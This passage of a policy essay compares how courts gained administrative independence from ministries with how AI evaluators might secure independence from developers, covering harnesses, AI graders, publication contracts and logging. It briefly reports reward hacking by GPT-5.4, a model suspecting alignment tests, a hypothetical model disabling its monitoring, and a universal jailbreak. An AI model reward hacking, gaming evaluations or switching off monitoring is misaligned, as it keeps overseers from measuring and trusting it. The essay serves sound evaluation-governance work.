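One case in 455 is a low but uncertain rate. If the sample was random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from fewer than one to about 120 such cases per 10,000 potentially affected ones. The head of the agency apologised in November for not telling ministers and judges sooner, according to BBC News' *Courts boss apologises for not escalating IT bug to ministers sooner* (2025). He wrote to Parliament's Justice Committee about the checks that month and again the following March, in *Correspondence from Nick Goodwin, Chief Executive of HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2026).

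The agency controlled the judges' software and also decided whether the judges would learn that it was faulty, though nothing in this record suggests that anyone hid evidence to help the government win. A judge can ask both sides whether they sent anything that is missing from the file, but has no particular reason to ask without knowing about the fault. Alex Chalk, the justice secretary during the agency's first review, said that nobody had told him either, so having a minister answer for the courts, which is the usual argument for ministry-run courts, did not help here.

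### A judgment that could not leave the court

Croatia's appeal courts had a procedure for keeping their decisions consistent. After a panel decided a case, it sent the judgment to a registrations judge chosen by the court's president. Until this judge registered it, the judgment did not count as delivered and could not go to the parties.

In practice, the registrations judge could hold the judgment back and give the panel instructions. If the panel refused, the registrations judge could ask for a meeting of the section, the group of judges who handle that type of case. The meeting could adopt a "legal position" that bound every panel in the section, including the one that had already decided the case. The parties did not know who the registrations judge was, or that one had intervened.

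In the Hann-Invest case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) ruled on 11 July 2024 that EU law does not allow this. The judges who hear a case must be the ones who decide it. The registrations judge was not on the panel but could push it to change its decision. The section meeting went further by letting judges who had not heard the parties settle a point of law in their case, without giving the parties a chance to argue before the meeting.

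The procedure had a serious purpose, which was to keep two companies with the same dispute from getting opposite answers because their appeals went to different panels. Bačić Selanec and Petrić point out in *New Frontiers for Article 19(1) TEU* that the court's own Advocate General had come to the opposite conclusion. The judges accepted the aim of consistency and said a court may pursue it by sending a difficult case to a larger panel if the law sets clear conditions, the first panel has not yet begun to deliberate, and the parties can take part.

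No ministry was involved in the case, and Sanz-Caballero (2025) treats it as interference from inside the judiciary, which can affect even an institutionally independent court. The same thing could happen inside an AI evaluator. Suppose a researcher finds that a model hides its abilities, and the evaluator's director, who wants early access to the next model, holds back the report without giving a reason. The director might do this without any request from the developer. An assessor therefore has to ask who inside the evaluator, as well as outside it, can stop a report.

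### Whose software runs the test

To test an AI agent, an evaluator needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and records what it does. The UK's AI Security Institute built an open-source framework for such tests, called Inspect. Other evaluators can read its code, run it on their own computers and keep their copy even if the institute stops maintaining it.

METR moved its time-horizon tests from a framework called Vivaria to Inspect. It reported the change and retested models under the new setup, as OpenAI notes with approval. An evaluator that uses a harness hosted by the developer may not be able to do the same. If the developer updates the harness and the model's score then falls, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model or the harness has changed.

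An evaluator that owns its harness can still get the wrong score. Long tasks can exceed the amount of text a model can take into account, so some harnesses use compaction, which keeps the information the model still needs. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its hacking exercises with compaction. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model.

OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own tool for AI agents, because customers are likely to use the same tool. This is a good reason to include Codex, but not to use it alone. An evaluator that also runs the tasks in its own harness can publish both scores. If the Codex score is higher, the evaluator's harness was probably limiting the model's performance; if it is lower, a test in Codex alone would have understated the model's ability.

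When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against requests for help with hacking, OpenAI supplied malicious queries, and the institute's experts used OpenAI's Codex to build their attack software. They still found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the safeguards across those queries, so borrowing tools did not prevent an unwelcome finding in this case. But the test provides little evidence about kinds of harmful request that were not on OpenAI's list.

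A developer's interface can also limit how much of a model's written reasoning an evaluator reads, because the developer may pass on only a summary. Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows why access to the full reasoning matters. The test suggested to the model that high scores might block its release or lead the developer to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly in each version of the test, which is reassuring. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a control condition.

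A one-paragraph summary of several pages could easily leave out a passing remark about being tested, even accidentally. Apollo Research would then have had only the reassuring scores. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research the reasoning itself in evaluations since GPT-5. An evaluator that normally gets summaries could ask for the full text of 100 runs, chosen at random after the test, to see what the summaries left out.

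### AI models as graders

A short program can check the answer to a sum, but someone or something has to read a long report or a conversation to grade it. Evaluators often use another AI model for this because it can grade thousands of answers overnight. The company whose model is being tested may also supply the grader. If the grader runs on that company's servers, the company can see the scoring rules.

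AI graders tend to score their own output above equally good work by others, a bias called self-preference, so a model is a bad choice to grade itself. Graders can also miss what matters, as happened at Anthropic when an automated agent's summaries exposed only one of three saboteurs.

A model can also score well by cheating. GPT-5.4's first results in METR's tests would have put its time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about six hours when METR stopped counting them. METR could make this correction because it had the records of what the model did and could overrule the first score.

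To see what a biased grader does to a comparison, suppose that a is the chance that it accepts a good answer and b the chance that it accepts a bad one. If a model's true success rate is s, the grader will report

r = a × s + b × (1 − s).

Suppose two models each succeed 40% of the time, and a grader accepts 95% of good answers from both. If the grader also accepts 20% of the first model's bad answers, that model's score is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 50%. If the second model comes from the same company as the grader, and the grader accepts 30% of its bad answers, its score is 56%, a six-point lead that comes entirely from the grader.

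People can measure a and b by grading a random sample of the same answers. The evaluator can then calculate the true rate with s = (r − b) / (a − b), which for the first model is (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.95 − 0.2) = 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 30%, the evaluator needs about 290 bad answers from each model. Since only 60% of the answers are bad, people would have to grade about 480 from each.

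A grader from another company avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it may share the same weaknesses, such as a bias toward long, confident answers. People also need to check its grading. Checking 960 answers at ten minutes each would take 160 hours, so a small evaluator may prefer to use a smaller sample and make a more modest claim.

### What developers say about publication

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how outside testers may publish their work and includes excerpts from the company's contracts. OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications to protect confidential information and make sure the facts are right, but the contracts, read literally, let it do more than that.

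One excerpt requires the evaluator to submit its work for approval in writing "prior to any publication or disclosure". It lists no grounds for refusal and sets no deadline for OpenAI to answer. It also treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work the evaluator produced by using them. A model counts as unreleased if it is not public on the date the evaluator proposes to publish.

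If OpenAI decided not to release a model but kept using it internally, the evaluator's findings would stay confidential, even if they concerned the risks of that use.

Under another, milder excerpt, most information stops being confidential after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial results from the publicly available version of a model without approval. This permission is less useful to a pre-deployment evaluator, who has usually tested an earlier version, though the evaluator could repeat the test on the public model if it still has the time and money. One excerpt also makes the contract terms confidential, which could stop an evaluator from telling readers what it had agreed to.

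These excerpts are illustrative, and other clauses may limit OpenAI's power. The company also says that no payment depends on the results, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that came out after its review. These reports are good evidence that OpenAI approves real evaluations, but they can't show how many reports the company has refused or what evaluators left out because they expected an objection.

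The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls for evaluators to keep to confidentiality agreements, report their results comprehensively and be open about limitations. It sets no rule on whether a developer may review a report before publication or block it, so a developer could follow the advice of the Forum, which is the developers' own industry body, and still keep a veto. The paper lists ways of sharing findings while protecting company secrets among the subjects for future work.

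### What evaluators accept, and where a veto begins

METR accepted a narrower form of control over its May 2026 risk report. The companies approved the release of non-public evidence but did not edit the report. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and wrote about such assessments on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR also withheld some information about which company did what and deliberately made the companies hard to compare. Buck sees a trade-off, because a company has more to lose by sharing information if readers will use it to rank the company against competitors.

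Buck also suggests sorting reports by whether their conclusions rely on facts they don't state. When a report says a model failed 14 of 200 tests, readers have to trust that the evaluator counted correctly. When it says the risks look acceptable "based on private facts", they have to trust the evaluator's judgment as well. The private facts may belong to the evaluator rather than the developer, since evaluators such as METR and the UK institute keep some of their own test material private. An assessor should therefore find out who wanted a passage removed.

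The same contract clause can cover both a developer's legitimate requests for changes and its vetoes. For example, an evaluator might want to publish that a model tried to switch off its monitoring in 14 of 200 runs, and the developer might object.

- The developer may show from its logs that two of the runs failed because of a broken server. The evaluator checks this and changes 14 of 200 to 12 of 198. This is a correction.
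- The developer may ask the evaluator to leave out the command the model used, because attackers could copy it. Readers lose a detail but still learn the result.
- The developer may say that the number itself is confidential because the model is not public. If the evaluator has to remove it, the developer has vetoed the finding, even if the contract calls this a confidentiality review.

The difference is whether readers can still learn what the evaluator concluded and how strong the evidence was. In the Croatian case, it also mattered that the registrations judge acted after the panel had decided and that the parties knew nothing about it. A developer's review is less worrying if the evaluator makes the final decision about its conclusions and can tell readers what the developer asked it to change.

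A slow review can also work like a temporary veto. If the developer launches the model four days after the evaluator finishes its report, and the review takes 14 days, the public sees the report ten days after the launch.

Even a perfect contract cannot stop an evaluator from softening its report to keep a client. A reader of Buck's post compared the problem with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company's fraud came to light. Buck agreed that the tension was concerning, but said that Redwood Research depended little on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them. An evaluator in that position has less reason to soften a report, though it may also see less.

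### Running the check

The assessor can put these questions to the contract, if possible to its actual text and not a summary.

| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| On what grounds can the developer ask for changes? | Factual errors and specific secrets, explained in writing | Approval "at its discretion", or no grounds at all |
| How long can a review take? | A fixed number of days, after which the evaluator may publish | No deadline |
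| Who decides if they disagree? | The evaluator on its conclusions, and an outsider on what counts as secret | The developer on both |
| What if the developer never releases the model? | The evaluator may publish its findings after a set time | The findings stay secret for as long as the model does |
| Can the evaluator describe these terms and any changes it had to make? | Yes, in the report | The terms are confidential |
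| Must the developer report faults in its tools? | Yes, promptly, even after publication | The developer decides whether a fault is worth mentioning |

The last question comes from the English courts. A developer may learn after an evaluation that its interface cut off long answers. If the developer considers the effect small and says nothing, the evaluator will leave a wrong score in its report.

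A second set of questions concerns the software. The evaluator's engineers will often know the answers better than its managers do.

| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the harness during the test? | The evaluator, which records each version | The developer, without notice |
| Who chose the test questions? | The evaluator, perhaps with some from the developer | All came from the developer |
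| Does the evaluator see full answers and reasoning? | Yes, or at least for runs it picks at random | It sees only summaries |
| Who grades the answers? | A program, people, or an AI model that people have checked on a sample | The developer's model, and nobody has checked it |
| Can the evaluator score the test again later? | Yes, from records on its own computers | Only the final scores left the developer's servers |

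A developer or evaluator may refuse to answer some of these questions. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little about its security. According to Buck, this made the ratings less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. But treating silence as harmless would reward the companies that disclose least. An assessor can count a missing answer against the arrangement and say that it was missing, so that nobody mistakes the lower rating for proof of a bad practice.

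Faulty tools are usually easier to fix than a developer's veto over publication. An evaluator that has kept its records can replace a biased grader and recalculate the scores within days. But good software cannot make up for a developer's power to block the report for any reason. An arrangement that allows this should fail the check, even if the developer has approved every report so far.

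## How courts took control of their own administration

Courts can ask for their own administration to prevent a ministry from reading their files or withdrawing their staff. Several countries have set one up. Some gave judges control of the money, staff and records, but others left a minister with enough power to interfere later.

### The United States in 1939

For 150 years, executive departments administered the US federal courts. The Treasury did it first, followed by the Interior Department in 1849 and the Justice Department in 1870. The Justice Department was the most awkward choice because it prosecutes federal crimes and defends the government against lawsuits. The Federal Judicial Center's *Landmark Legislation* reports that by the early twentieth century, some judges were complaining that the department's oversight was ineffective and threatened to interfere with their work.

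An early proposal, part of President Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 bill to enlarge the Supreme Court, would have created a "proctor" to collect data on the courts and recommend where to send judges. Many district judges resisted because they were used to running their own courts. After the bill failed, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes had senior judges work on a narrower law with the American Bar Association and Justice Department officials. By then the department's officials agreed that efficiency and judicial independence both required a separate agency. Their support probably made the change much easier, because the department was giving up its own powers.

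The act of 7 August 1939 created the Administrative Office of the US Courts. Its main rules were these:

- The Supreme Court appointed the director and could dismiss him, but a conference of senior judges from the regional appeals courts supervised his work. Hughes insisted on that supervision.
- The department's powers over court clerks and other staff passed to the new office. So did unspent money, audit records and, as far as practicable, the employees who audited the courts' accounts.
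- The director prepared the budget request and the judges approved it. The president's budget then had to include it unrevised, although the budget bureau could add its own recommendations.
- The office's employees could not practise law in the federal courts.
- The director wrote a public annual report, with copies for Congress and the attorney general.

The budget rule was a compromise. If the judges asked for $10 million and the budget bureau thought $8 million was enough, Congress would see both figures. It could still choose the lower one, but the executive could no longer cut the request before Congress saw it.

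The act left the US marshals, who enforce court orders, under the attorney general, so a judge who ruled against the government still needed the government's officers to carry out the ruling. In 1939 the marshals also paid out some of the courts' money.

The act also gave senior judges more power over their colleagues. It set up a council of appeals judges in each region and required district judges to carry out their council's administrative directions promptly. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Administrative Bodies*, the councils ordered judges to decide long-pending cases and to stagger their holidays. In 1965 one council went further and ordered Stephen Chandler, a district judge in Oklahoma, to take no action in any case. The council soon let him keep the cases he already had, and in 1970 the Supreme Court declined to intervene. The reform had made the courts more independent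 as an institution, but it did little to protect Chandler from other judges.

### Separate services and councils

South Australia's Courts Administration Act of 1993 put the heads of the state's main courts in charge of a joint administration, free from ministerial control. They still depend on the government and parliament for their budget. The arrangement is simple, but it requires a few very senior judges to work as managers as well.

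Ireland's Courts Service Act of 1998 moved court administration from the Department of Justice to a separate agency. Judges hold a majority on the agency's board, which also includes lawyers and staff. A chief executive runs the agency day to day and answers to parliament for its spending, so judges can set its direction without managing the buildings themselves.

In the Netherlands, a Council for the Judiciary has acted as an intermediary between the minister and the courts since 2002. It divides the budget among the courts and supports their management, but the minister kept broad supervisory powers. *Judicial Independence and Separation of Powers* (2016) argues that these powers violate judicial independence and the separation of powers, because executive officials supervising court operations became closely involved in how judges handled cases.

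Court managers can affect cases without mentioning a particular one. For years, Dutch courts' funding depended largely on how many cases they finished. Suppose a court receives €1,000 for each case of a certain type, and a judge normally finishes one a day. If the judge spends three days on a difficult case, the court earns €1,000 instead of €3,000, and a manager has a reason to ask why the case took so long. In December 2012, about 700 Dutch judges signed a manifesto complaining that this kind of pressure was harming the quality of their work. They directed much of their anger at the judiciary's own managers.

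South Africa has moved toward judicial control of court administration in stages. A presidential proclamation created the Office of the Chief Justice in 2010, and on 1 October 2014 the office began taking over staff and functions from the Justice Department. The justice minister said this would strengthen the judiciary's institutional independence, according to SAnews' *New moves in Judiciary* (2014). But the office was itself a national government department, and the transfer concerned the higher courts. In 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa announced a joint committee of the executive and the judiciary to plan the remaining steps.

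In July 2026 Chief Justice Mandisa Maya said that the judiciary was still only partially independent. *SA Courts Buckle as Judicial Independence Remains Unfinished Business* (allAfrica, 2026) reports her view that weak institutions had become a constitutional failure, at a time when the courts were short of money and staff and their infrastructure was failing. A chief justice has an interest in asking for more money, but her complaint came almost twelve years after the transfer that was supposed to strengthen the courts.

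| Reform | Who took over administration | What stayed with the executive |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1939 | An office under a conference of senior judges | The marshals, and a right to comment on the budget request |
| South Australia, 1993 | The heads of the main courts | Influence over the budget |
| Ireland, 1998 | An agency whose board has a majority of judges | Influence over the budget |
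| Netherlands, 2002 | A judicial council | Broad supervision of court management |
| South Africa, 2010–2014 | A government department that works for the chief justice | Influence over the budget, and most administration of the lower courts |

### Shared control of the ministry's machines

Since the Hessian network ruling, several German states have adopted a compromise in which the executive or its provider keeps running the computers, but a commission that includes judges can inspect what the technicians do. Saxony created such a commission in 2018 through the Sächsischer Landtag's *Gesetz zur organisatorischen Verselbstständigung der Leitstelle für Informationstechnologie der sächsischen Justiz* (2018), which also made the justice system's IT coordination office a separate organisation.

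These bodies vary a lot in strength. On the IT council for Bavaria's ordinary courts, the judges' elected representatives have two of the five votes. In Thuringia, an amendment to the Landtag's bill *Thüringer Gesetz über den Einsatz von Informations- und Kommunikationstechnik* would have let the control commission comment before the courts started using the government's central IT services, but not refuse those services. The Thüringer Verwaltungsrichterverein pointed out that the state's e-government law already took much more account of parliament's separate position than the bill took of the courts'.

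Bremen's commission is one of the stronger ones. The state's *IT-Justizgesetz* (2022) puts each case file under the authority of the court handling it, even though Dataport, the public IT provider, runs the system. The act gives special protection to draft judgments, notes on documents, records of deliberations and votes, and logs of how judges use their computers.

A technician may open a judge's draft with the judge's consent, which the provider should record, or when running the system requires it. Otherwise, for example when a finance official is curious about a tax case, the commission would have to approve the access first. The two judges hold four of its six votes, and a decision needs more than half, so together they can approve or block a request. If they disagree, the judge who wants to refuse needs only the prosecutor or the court officer to produce a three-three tie, which blocks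 the request. The prosecutor and the court officer cannot pass a decision by themselves, which matters because the prosecution is a party to every criminal case. The judges' representative councils elect the two judges, so neither the minister nor a court president picks them.

The act also bars justice department staff from using computer records to profile individuals or monitor their performance, except in disciplinary and supervisory matters where there is a concrete suspicion of misuse. Statistics about judges' work must be anonymous and aggregated, but a court's own leadership can get the more detailed data it needs to assign cases and supervise judges. The act therefore gives Bremen judges more protection from the department than from the president of their court.

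The commission can veto access to data but not the choice of system. The department must involve the commission in major IT changes but does not need its agreement. If the act conflicts with the city's general IT rules, the departments settle the conflict after consulting the commission, and their solution must respect the act's aims. The commission also depends on the justice department for money, and the department awards the contracts when the commission needs outside experts.

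Expertise could be a problem for any commission of this kind, since its members are lawyers who have to check the work of professional technicians. A 2015 bill before the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag allowed members up to 20 working days of training per term and estimated that the commission's office would need at most half a full-time post. That would cost far less than a separate IT service for the courts, but it also suggests that the government expected the commission to do little checking.

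The Neue Richtervereinigung (2015), a judges' association, welcomed that bill's limits on administrators and its logging rules. But it reminded parliament that the Hessian ruling had set only a legal minimum, and that lawmakers were free to give judges a larger say. It also described the state's replacement of its court servers, which required four organisations to coordinate and took more than a year to plan. The first attempt failed because the new storage was too small, the next also went wrong, and work in the courts came to a standstill. A control commission can do little about such failures, although it can find out who opened a file.

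In Baden-Württemberg, by contrast, an IT centre inside the Stuttgart court of appeal manages the justice system's projects and contracts, while a state agency runs about 17,500 workstations at some 260 sites. *Informationstechnik und Digitalisierung in der Justiz* (2026), a report by the state's audit office, the Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg, found that the two worked well together. When the state's standard electronic file did not meet the courts' needs, the justice system got its own version, although users complained to the auditors that it was slow. The audit was about cost and performance, so it is not evidence about independence.

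All of these arrangements may soon need revising, because Germany's justice ministers want a first version of a national cloud for the courts by the end of 2026 and regular operation from 2028. A commission that can inspect one state's provider will then need a way to inspect a platform shared by all 16 states.

### When the courts' own office monitored the judges

The US courts had run their own administration for more than 60 years when some judges accused that administration of spying on them.

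In December 2000 a committee of judges, worried about the rapid growth of internet traffic, asked the Administrative Office to analyse it. The Judicial Conference of the United States (2001), the successor to the 1939 conference of senior judges, recorded that much of the growth appeared to come from personal use. The office then told chief judges in confidence about possible misuse on their courts' computers, following a policy the conference had adopted years earlier.

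Alex Kozinski, an appeals judge in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, said the office had warned nobody about the monitoring, which he thought might break federal wiretapping law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Defiant Judges Bar Monitoring of Staff Net Use*, the letters to chief judges identified individual computers and when someone had used them to visit sites such as those offering music, pornography or gambling.

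In May 2001 the Ninth Circuit's council voted unanimously to switch the software off, and it stayed off for a week. The same internet gateway served two other circuits, so they lost the software as well. CBS News reported that the shutdown affected about 10,000 court employees.

The software also detected attempts to break into the network. Leonidas Ralph Mecham, who ran the Administrative Office, wrote that the shutdown might have exposed more than 180 court sites to undetected attacks. The Ninth Circuit's chief judge, Mary Schroeder, replied that her technicians had investigated every rumoured breach and found nothing. Even if she was right about that week, Mecham had a serious point, because software has to monitor traffic to detect an attack, though records of that traffic can also show who was listening to music.

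The judges reached a compromise in which the Ninth Circuit switched the software back on, and the office stopped using it to identify large music and film files at all three of the judiciary's gateways until there were proper rules. In September the conference confirmed that the office would run the gateways under the judges' direction. It adopted a general policy on internet use but sent the section on privacy back to a committee, according to the U.S. Courts' *Judicial Conference Approves Recommendations on Electronic Case File Availability and Internet Use* (2001). Edith Jones, an appeals judge in Texas, had warned that under the committee's proposals "suspicion and paranoia may become rampant", in a letter that the digital rights group EFF posted online.

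The complaint was about web browsing, and nobody claimed that the office had read draft judgments. It still closely resembled the complaint in Hesse, where administrators could also see what judges did on the network. Moving the network from the executive to the courts had not removed that power. Public defenders also used the network, so an office working for the judges could see the browsing of lawyers who argued cases before those judges.

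The American judges had a quick way to stop the monitoring, which the Hessian judges lacked. One council of American judges switched the software off, and a larger body of judges settled the dispute within about four months. An AI evaluator that moves its tests from a developer's servers to a publicly owned computer would need a similarly quick way to stop monitoring, because the new computer will also have administrators.

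### Judicial councils under political control

Many European countries give a judicial council a role in appointing, promoting or disciplining judges, and some councils also manage money. A council can protect judges from the government only if the government does not control it.

In Poland, 15 of the 25 members of the National Council of the Judiciary are judges. Other judges used to choose these 15. A law of December 2017 gave that choice to the lower house of parliament, where the governing party had a majority. The council kept its power to propose candidates for judgeships, but politicians now selected most of its members. The European network of judicial councils suspended it in 2018 and expelled it in 2021.

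Hungary's government weakened the country's council of judges by moving powers elsewhere. From 2012, the president of the National Office for the Judiciary, whom parliament elects, held most of the administrative power, and the council could do little to control her. A 2023 reform gave the council considerably more authority. In November 2024, however, it joined the justice ministry, the supreme court and the judicial office in an agreement that tied higher pay for judges to court reforms. The ENCJ visited Budapest two months later and reported serious continuing problems, including with judges' pay and freedom to speak out. A council with strong legal powers may still be in a weak position if the government decides what its judges earn.

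In the ENCJ's 2025 survey, judges rated the independence of their own councils on a ten-point scale, and national averages ranged from 3.4 to 9.7. Spain's and Bulgaria's councils scored very low and Hungary's scored low, while those in Finland, Ireland, Romania and the UK scored above 8. The ENCJ concluded that having a council is not enough, and that much depends on how its members are chosen and how they then behave. This admission is credible because the ENCJ is itself an association of councils. However, judges may also give high ratings to a council that protects them from justified criticism.

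Academic research is no more encouraging. Nuno Garoupa and Tom Ginsburg compared judicial councils internationally in *Guarding the Guardians* (2009) and found little relationship between having one and the quality of the judiciary. David Kosař's *Perils of Judicial Self-Government in Transitional Societies* (2016) compares the Czech Republic, where the ministry kept a central role, with Slovakia, which created a powerful council. Kosař argues that the Slovak reform mainly strengthened court presidents and other senior judges, on whom ordinary judges then depended. In *Judicial Independence in the EU* (2020), Jerg Gutmann and Stefan Voigt found that EU countries with stronger formal guarantees of independence tended to have less of it in practice, and suggested that cultural traits such as trust could help explain this.

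This does not show that guarantees do harm. Suppose ten countries with weak courts score 4 out of 10 for independence, create councils while preparing to join the EU, and later score 5. Another ten countries have strong courts, leave them under ministries and score 8 throughout. Comparing the two groups today makes councils look three points worse than ministries, while comparing scores over time suggests that councils add one point. Neither figure measures the effect of a council, because the two groups started with different scores and joining the EU brought many other reforms.

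### The price of self-administration

A minister who runs the courts can argue for their budget in cabinet. Judges who take over the administration lose that advocate and have to deal with the finance ministry themselves. In *Gewaltenteilung als Verfassungsprinzip* (2010), Udo Hochschild, a retired German judge who favours separating the courts from the executive, lists the courts' resources among the executive's means of influence, and also discusses appointments, promotions and supervision. A court service that manages its own money but has no say in how much it gets is still exposed to influence through its resources.

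Technical skill is also expensive. Schleswig-Holstein's government lacked the staff positions for separate court IT and did not want to give up the savings from a shared provider. Even a large judiciary can struggle with security. In August 2025 the US federal courts announced extra protection for sensitive documents after sophisticated attacks on their case management system, which they run and are responsible for securing themselves. A ministry's system might have been just as vulnerable.

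The most difficult objection concerns accountability. If judges spend public money badly, voters cannot remove them, and a minister with no power over the courts cannot reasonably take the blame. Even the Neue Richtervereinigung, which wanted more IT staff in the courts, did not want court IT to become a self-sufficient unit outside the democratic chain of responsibility. It also opposed moving the IT office to a higher court, because it feared that the specialised courts, the regional courts and the large local courts would lose out when technicians were scarce.

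Hochschild builds his argument on Montesquieu's remark that even virtue needs limits. Good intentions are not enough, because conscientious officials can also go too far. This is a strong argument for taking power over the courts away from ministers, but it applies equally to the senior judges who receive that power. Ireland addresses this by having a chief executive explain the spending to parliament, and the 1939 American act required a public report every year. Both measures let outsiders examine the administration without giving them control over cases.

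### Conditions that recur where independence held

In the cases that went reasonably well, the government could not choose or dismiss the people in charge on its own. American judges choose the head of their administration, and Bremen's judges elect their members of the commission. Poland's council lost its independence when politicians took over the selection of its judges, though it kept most of its formal powers. The rules on appointments are therefore a better guide to independence than the list of powers.

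Individual judges also need protection from their own administration. The 2001 dispute ended fairly well because a regional council was strong enough to defy the central office. Bremen lets any judge who suspects a breach complain directly to the commission. Chandler had no comparable protection from his own colleagues. Kosař's account of Slovakia suggests that the problem can affect a whole judiciary.

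Funding and technical competence also matter, but there is less evidence about them. South Africa's experience suggests that moving staff achieves less than people hope if funding remains poor. The 1939 rule on budget requests seems a sensible remedy, but it guarantees only that Congress hears what the judges want.

These conditions come from a small and uneven set of cases. Courts attract attention when there is a lawsuit, a new law or a scandal, so a ministry that has left its judges alone for 50 years is unlikely to be included. German ministries still run most of the country's courts, yet German judges have a good reputation for independence. Countries that already respect their judges may also be more willing to let them run the courts, in which case the reform is partly a result of judicial independence.

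General politics makes the comparison even harder, because the governments that weakened the councils in Poland and Hungary also changed the constitutional courts and would probably have pressured the judiciary under any model of administration. A separate council did not stop them, but it forced Poland's government to pass a law in public, which other judges and European courts could then challenge. By contrast, a ministry that already runs the courts' servers can change an administrator's permissions in an afternoon without asking parliament.

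## Choosing safeguards for AI evaluators and regulators

American judges got control of their own administration in 1939 partly because the Justice Department was willing to give it up. But few AI developers would give an evaluator their servers or the weights of an unreleased model, so the evaluator usually has to limit what the developer can do with them. A contract is the mildest safeguard because it restricts how the developer uses its powers without removing any of them. Other safeguards give the evaluator part of the control, move the test to a different machine, or put someone else in charge of paying and supervising the evaluator. Safeguards that remove more of the developer's control usually take longer to arrange.

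### Contract terms

A contract can set a testing window and extend it whenever access fails. If an evaluator has 20 business days and the developer's server is down for three of them, the window closes three business days later. The contract can also require notice before the developer withdraws access, for example 30 days, with an exception for suspected theft of the model. An evaluator running a two-week test could then expect to finish it, though no contract can stop a government from ordering the developer to end access. These clauses would take little more than lawyers' time to draft, and developers could agree to them now. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends independent mediation for disputes about access, so that they do not use up the testing window.

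A ban on logging the evaluator's questions is harder to rely on. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google's announcement of a new way to test its models, that no-logging rules and strict contracts have long kept outsiders' questions confidential. But the project's technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), points out that such arrangements depend on trust. It cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models, though that research concerned benchmarks in general and does not show that anyone broke a no-logging promise.

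Developers also have a reason to keep logs, because logs can help prevent model theft. Hurel and colleagues recommend recording and reviewing evaluators' sessions, among other security controls. A contract could balance preventing theft with keeping evaluators' questions private by letting a program watch for signs of theft, such as an unusual number of queries, and allowing a person to read the questions only after an alarm. The developer would have to tell the evaluator about each alarm.

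### Legal protection for good-faith research

Some tests work only if the developer does not know who is running them. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a developer detects a cyberattack that is split into harmless-looking pieces and sent from five accounts. If the developer provides a special account for the test, its staff know what to expect. Opening five ordinary accounts instead may break the terms of service, and the developer could close the accounts or sue. An evaluator that uses ordinary accounts to check for model substitution may face the same problem.

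*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a safe harbour, which would legally protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they follow disclosed rules for testing, report flaws responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. It would cover suspensions because a researcher who loses access cannot finish the work, even if nobody sues.

Developers can offer much of this without a law, by publishing permission to test and a promise not to retaliate. Many software companies already offer something similar to people who report security flaws. The promise is easy to make, but a developer can withdraw it.

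Auditors may need legal protection too, because they are usually much smaller than the companies they audit. A lawsuit over a report that lowered a developer's share price could ruin an auditor even if the report was right. An auditor that fears this may turn down the riskiest models, which need an outside check the most. But if a law protected auditors so broadly that neither they nor the developer were liable for harm that an audit should have prevented, the victims would have nobody to sue.

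### Shared control of the servers

Shared control makes it harder for a developer's staff to read an evaluator's questions unnoticed. The German IT control commissions try to give judges' files the same protection. The developer and the evaluator could agree on a short list of administrators, none of whom works on the model under test. Companies negotiating a merger use similar "clean teams", whose members may see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

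The administrators' actions would go into a log that neither side can secretly change. One method gives each entry a hash calculated from the entry and the previous entry's hash. The evaluator receives the latest hash every hour. If someone later deletes entry 400 out of 1,000, all the hashes after it change, and the last one no longer matches the evaluator's copy.

The technology for tamper-evident logs exists, and using it mainly takes staff time. But a log is useful only if it records every access. If an administrator copies the server's memory by a route that bypasses the log, there is no entry and so no tampering to detect. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes tamper-evident logs across a company's infrastructure only at its highest level of assurance, which is not yet feasible, but logging one evaluation on a few servers is a much smaller job.

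### The developers' security case

Developers have good reasons for not giving up more control. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In August 2025 attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot made by the software company Salesloft and used them to take large volumes of data from companies that had connected the chatbot to their systems. A small evaluator with weak security could likewise give attackers a way into a large developer's systems.

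Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, consulted 39 experts to match types of access with security risks. In their Access–Risk Matrix, "high" means that the access is a main mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" that it contributes little or only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

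| Type of access | Stealing the model | Learning how to build a similar one | Tampering with the model | Getting around its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
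| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall. They also warn that stolen passwords and accounts left open after an evaluation ends make every other risk worse. Hardware security keys and accounts that expire automatically are cheap remedies.

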